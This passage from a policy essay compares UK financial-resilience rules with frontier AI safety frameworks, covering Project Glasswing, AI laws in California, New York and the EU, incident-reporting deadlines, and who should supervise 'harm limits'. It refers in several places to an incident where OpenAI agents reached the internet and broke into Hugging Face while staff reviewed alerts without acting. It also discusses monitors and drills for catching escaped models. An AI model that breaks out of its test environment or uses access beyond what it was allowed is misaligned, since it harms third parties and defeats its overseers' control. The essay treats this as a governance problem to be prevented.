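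The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it doesn't show how much a response could reduce the harm from each hazard. A registry might help companies find every copy of an escaped model, but it would do less about a virus that had already spread to several countries. It's also unclear how to tell when a society has prepared enough. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) makes a start by proposing ways to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI.

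AI companies have become enthusiastic about this kind of protection. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls on the US government to make a resilience plan covering all its departments, and the company also supports giving more trusted defenders access to AI security tools. These proposals are sensible, but they also suit the companies, because taxpayers and potential victims would pay for much of the work.

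### Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to prepare outsiders is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that other developers would soon have similar models, perhaps without comparable safeguards. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave access to organizations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

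This is assume-failure planning on a large scale. Anthropic assumed that dangerous hacking abilities would reach people who would misuse them, and tried to reduce the damage those people could do.

The project found flaws quickly. In its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One partner, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Mythos Preview had also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

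Repairs have been much slower, particularly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

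That percentage may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and because 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. But a published fix protects only the people who install it. Companies that repair their own software have moved faster. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool used a less powerful model to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

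Critics doubt both the results and the way Anthropic reports them. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, since they would help attackers. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can check its claims later. But about five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck examined the public records and found that the lists did not match one another or account for the 421 fixes Anthropic was then claiming.

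It's also hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 major organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its advantage in finding flaws was less certain, because Glasswing also brought a lot of money and attention to the search. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

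Early access helps only while defenders stay ahead, and their lead was short. Within a month, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch AI found a wider gap between the two on harder tests. Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In July, AISI put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Not every new open-weight model keeps up. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, well below the newest leaders. But if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, defenders had about five months between the start of Glasswing and the release of a comparable open-weight model.

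In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict such abilities to well-meaning users. The slow repairs are more worrying because real attacks move quickly. In September, US government agencies had three days to fix a GitLab flaw that attackers were already using (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). Two weeks is a reasonable time to write a fix while a flaw remains secret, but far too long once attackers know about it.

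Anthropic seems to have drawn the same lesson. When it expanded the project, it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repaired software to users. In October it also moved to a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals. A harm limit for this risk would have to be based on how long dangerous flaws remain open on computers in use, because finding 10,000 flaws does not protect anyone until someone installs the repairs.

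A similar head start would achieve less against biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine must be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed. Five months' warning would help only if governments had already built most of what they needed to respond.

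## Who would set the limits and check them?

In UK finance, each firm sets its own impact tolerances, its board approves them, and regulators can challenge them and punish failures. A frontier AI developer usually writes its own safety framework and judges whether it has followed it. California and the EU have made parts of these frameworks enforceable, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws appears to require a harm limit, so someone would still have to set one and check it.

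### Who answers for a failure

The PRA and the FCA define the kind of harm that a tolerance must prevent, and the firm chooses the number of hours. Supervisors can ask to see the firm's reasoning at any time and make it pay for a report from an outside expert. A named senior manager is accountable for the firm's operations. Regulators can fine individuals, as they did with TSB's former chief information officer.

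| Question | UK bank | AI developer under its own framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the limit? | The bank, using the regulators' definition of intolerable disruption | The developer |
| Who approves it? | The board | Executives or the board, depending on the company |
| Who sees the evidence? | Supervisors, who can demand more | Staff, outside reviewers whom the developer admits, and the public in part |
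| Who can punish a failure? | The PRA and the FCA | Nobody outside the company, unless the failure also breaks a law |

AI developers have internal checks, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly. The company has also expanded the channels employees can use to report possible breaches of its policy.

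A developer that breaks its own safety rules usually decides how much the breach matters. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses, including a round of evaluations finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Six months may well be the better interval, and Anthropic disclosed all of this voluntarily, but a bank that missed a regulator's deadline could not change the deadline itself.

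### What the AI laws add

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing in AI law to a rule on tolerable harm. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each severe risk, a signatory must decide in advance what would make the risk acceptable, and justify the choice. Signatories normally do this by defining measurable tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and allowing a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

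This is an if-then commitment that a regulator can enforce. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the developer still writes the tiers, and a tier based on a model's ability does not specify how quickly staff must stop a model that has escaped. A signatory could add a harm limit to its criteria, but the Code does not require this.

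California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. If a company breaks its published framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A change as large as Anthropic's in February 2026 would therefore seem legal if the company explained it.

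Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). She had objected that the earlier bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, and smaller frontier developers will have lighter duties, such as publishing reports about their models (Davis Polk).

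Unlike California's law, New York's will be administered by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can write further rules. Large developers will file disclosure statements every two years and share the cost of the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators removed the bill's original requirement that these developers also hire outside auditors.

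Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a number of hours into a statute. But transparency can only reveal a harm limit that a developer has already set, and so far no developer seems to have set one.

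### How soon companies must report

All these regimes require companies to report serious incidents, but the deadlines range from hours to weeks:

| Rules | What the company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
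| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after identifying the incident | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Applies to signatories |
| EU's DORA | Major technology incidents at financial firms | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | In force |
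| UK financial rules | Problems that could seriously harm customers or the firm | Immediately, with no general limit in hours | In force |

Penalties under New York's RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not use it to claim damages.

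A developer can meet a reporting deadline even if it let the harm continue for far too long, because the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and it disclosed its role the next day. The disclosure would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, although the agents had reached the internet twelve days earlier.

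The July break-in might not have been reportable in California. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The other incidents it covers are mainly catastrophic harm and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Banks have to report much less serious failures, which gives their supervisors a chance to spot a weakness before it causes a disaster. To have the same chance, an AI regulator would need to hear about near misses, such as an agent that reached the internet but did no damage.

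### How financial rules already reach AI suppliers

Financial regulators have reason to care about AI companies because banks increasingly depend on them. Third-party AI has reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to the latest AI survey by the Bank of England and the FCA (Wraight, 2026). If many banks rely on the same model, one fault could disrupt them all.

The UK's critical third parties regime addresses this kind of dependence. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier. They can make and enforce rules, demand information and carry out investigations, according to HM Treasury (2024). Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons'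 *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. Tech Monitor reports that they must also test their resilience and regularly assess themselves. Under the regulators' rules, each supplier must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for the services in question, which is a version of the impact tolerance.

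The Treasury designated four cloud companies as critical third parties in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. The law sets no maximum, so the Treasury could add them, although it expects the number to remain small.

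The FCA explains that designation brings only a supplier's systemically important services to finance under oversight, not its whole business. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, regulators could ask how quickly banks would regain access to their model after an outage. They would have no obvious authority over a hacking test unrelated to banks, so the July break-in would probably have fallen outside the regime. Google's cloud business is already under oversight, but that does not make the UK's financial regulators responsible for Google DeepMind's safety framework.

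The EU has a similar system under DORA. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that European regulators designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the large cloud companies, IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services.

UK authorities have also told financial firms to prepare for attackers who use AI. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement warning that frontier models could already outperform a skilled practitioner at hacking, and do so faster and at lower cost. The statement, on the FCA's website, urges firms to fix flaws faster, check the software they get from suppliers, consider automated defenses and make sure they can recover quickly. It introduces no new expectations. In September the FCA published what firms had told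 it about using frontier AI in their defenses, again without adding rules (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

On 19 November the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk, which are also not binding. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that attackers can now exploit some flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months, so the regulators want firms to look for weaknesses continuously. They advise boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not only that they are well designed. They also want human oversight of AI to be "capable of changing outcomes." The regulators issued draft cyber guidance on the same day, which clarifies how existing rules apply without adding to them, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026).

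An AI developer could benefit from following the advice about human oversight. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed the alert about the company's agents, but the review changed nothing.

### Shelby's framework for banks that use AI

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), from the University of Oxford, is the most developed attempt to bring AI into the resilience rules. It argues that most AI governance focuses on whether a system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules focus on whether a service survives when the system fails. A bank could use a fair and accurate model and still be in serious trouble if the supplier withdrew it overnight.

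Under Shelby's framework, a bank first lists every AI component behind each important business service, including those hidden inside purchased software. It then judges how much the service depends on each component and how easily the service could continue without that component. Some components are easy to swap for another model. Others are "degradable," because staff or simpler software could keep a reduced service going. A component is "irreducible" if the service would stop without it.

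| Shelby's example | Judgment | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers customers' questions | Important, but call center staff can take over | Keep enough trained staff and rehearse the switch |
| A model that monitors payments, after the bank has scrapped its old rule-based system | Important and irreducible | Monitor its accuracy and consider keeping a working set of rules as a fallback |
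| One supplier's model used in several services | Perhaps minor in each, but serious in total | Assess the supplier as a whole and make its model replaceable |

Shelby also wants impact tolerances to cover wrong output. A credit model may keep processing every application on time while its decisions get worse, for example because the bank has started lending to a new kind of customer. The bank should therefore track the model's accuracy and set in advance the level below which the service counts as failed. As a hypothetical example, a bank could test its payment monitor each day on 200 old payments that investigators had already classified, and switch to its fallback if the monitor got more than ten wrong.

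This is a practical answer to the objection that time limits miss errors in a service that keeps running. It also fits with UK regulators' observation in October 2025 that the most mature firms had considered measures beyond duration, including the value and volume affected (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). But it works best for tasks with known answers. Shelby also acknowledges that a bank will find it much harder to monitor a supplier's model that it can't inspect and that may change without notice.

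The framework is strictest about fallbacks. Shelby does not count a documented fallback as a control unless the firm has the resources to run it. Many firms name human oversight as their protection against AI errors, but people can take over only if the firm still employs enough of them and they have practiced doing the work without AI. A bank that shrinks its call center to save money after introducing a chatbot may unintentionally lose its fallback.

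Developers could apply the same test to their own safeguards. If a safety framework relies on engineers to intervene when automated monitors fail, the developer should hold regular drills in which it switches off the monitors and sees whether the engineers can find the problem. As developers hand more monitoring to AI, their engineers may lose the skills to do this.

Shelby's framework protects banks and their customers from losing a model, but it does not protect the public from what the model might do. Suppose a supplier's model breaks into a hospital's computer systems, and the supplier shuts the model down. A bank that had rehearsed its fallback would keep its payments running, but that would not help the hospital.

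### Leaving the limits to developers

Voluntary adoption would be the fastest way to get harm limits. OpenAI set its response times within a month of learning about its part in the Hugging Face break-in, faster than any legislature could have acted. Companies could also try different measures of time, reach and reversibility before any became law. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said of cyber resilience in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules" (Financial News).

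A company can drop a voluntary limit when it becomes expensive. A developer with a strict limit would have to stop more tests and spend more on monitoring, while a competitor without one carried on. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its general promise to pause. Outside assessors, such as those now working inside OpenAI, could check whether a company kept to its limit, but the company would choose the assessors and decide how much they could see.

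### Adding limits to AI law

Lawmakers could require each safety framework to include a harm limit, the tests behind it and the results. This would be a modest change to laws that already require developers to publish and follow their frameworks. California could then penalize a developer for exceeding the limit in its framework. The EU could add the requirement when it next revises its Code. New York's new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could perhaps ask developers how quickly they can stop a failed model, though it is less clear that it could set a maximum time.

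A penalty for exceeding a self-imposed limit would also encourage companies to set a generous one. The UK regime counters this by defining whose harm counts and letting supervisors challenge the limit. An AI law would need at least to define whose harm counts. It should also punish a company more heavily for hiding or avoiding a test than for failing one honestly, because otherwise companies would have a strong incentive to design easy tests.

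In the US, Congress might remove the states' role. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but other House Democrats opposed it within hours. Regular national audits could be more useful than several similar state laws if the auditors could test how a company responds to a failure. If they only checked documents, the audits would not make up for the freeze, which would stop states from trying anything stronger.

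### Appointing a supervisor

A supervisor with inspection powers could act before anything went wrong. It could question a limit that looked too generous, choose the scenario for a drill, watch the staff respond and require repairs by a fixed date. An attorney general who learns of a weakness from an incident report can act only after the incident. The FCA used its 2026 review to challenge firms that claimed they could recover from anything, although many firms still had weaknesses a year after the deadline.

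In July 2026 Sheldon Mills of the FCA said that the UK should review whether to regulate general-purpose AI models directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Mills was concerned with how models such as ChatGPT and Claude influence people's financial decisions, which is far from the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. A financial regulator would be a strange choice to supervise risks such as biological weapons or escaped agents, but a specialist body could borrow its methods.

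The obvious difficulty would be expertise. A supervisor judging whether a model could help build a weapon would need scientists as good as the developer's. Checking a harm limit is partly easier, because an inspector can time whether staff stop a decoy agent within an hour, but judging whether an hour is short enough requires much more knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute could advise on this, and a supervisor could copy the financial regulators' power to order expert reports at the company's expense. Companies could also pay for the supervisor itself, as they will in New York. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

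Deciding how much to publish is harder, because a full account of a failed drill could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker which monitor to avoid. Banks can keep their whole self-assessments private. An AI developer could instead publish its harm limits and whether it met them, and share the details only with the supervisor. People exposed to the risk would then at least know how much harm the company had decided to accept on their behalf.

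Applying the same minimum to every large developer would keep a company from losing business to competitors merely because it stopped a suspicious test. The minimum would have to depend on what a company's models can do, since a small developer with a weak model should not have to pay for round-the-clock monitoring.

**Borders** limit all three routes, although financial regulation offers some ways around them. The UK designated the European subsidiaries of several American cloud companies. DORA goes further and bars EU financial firms from using a critical supplier based outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated. A government could similarly require developers to accept inspections as a condition of access to its market. International standards could reduce duplication between countries, as the Basel Committee's principles do for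 banks. When the Treasury designated Bloomberg, Constantin Cotzias, a Bloomberg director, said that "a coherent global approach will be key" (Wraight).

A government can't use market access to pressure a developer that doesn't need customers in that country, such as a foreign company that releases its model's weights and sells nothing there. A supervisor could still inspect local cloud companies that run the model, but not private copies.

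The best arrangement would probably combine a legal duty to set and test harm limits with a supervisor that can challenge those limits. It could begin with internal agents, because the developer controls the computers they run on and OpenAI's response times are a starting point. In the meantime, voluntary limits would be useful, particularly if companies published their failed drills as well as the successful ones. A regulator will need that evidence to decide what is achievable.
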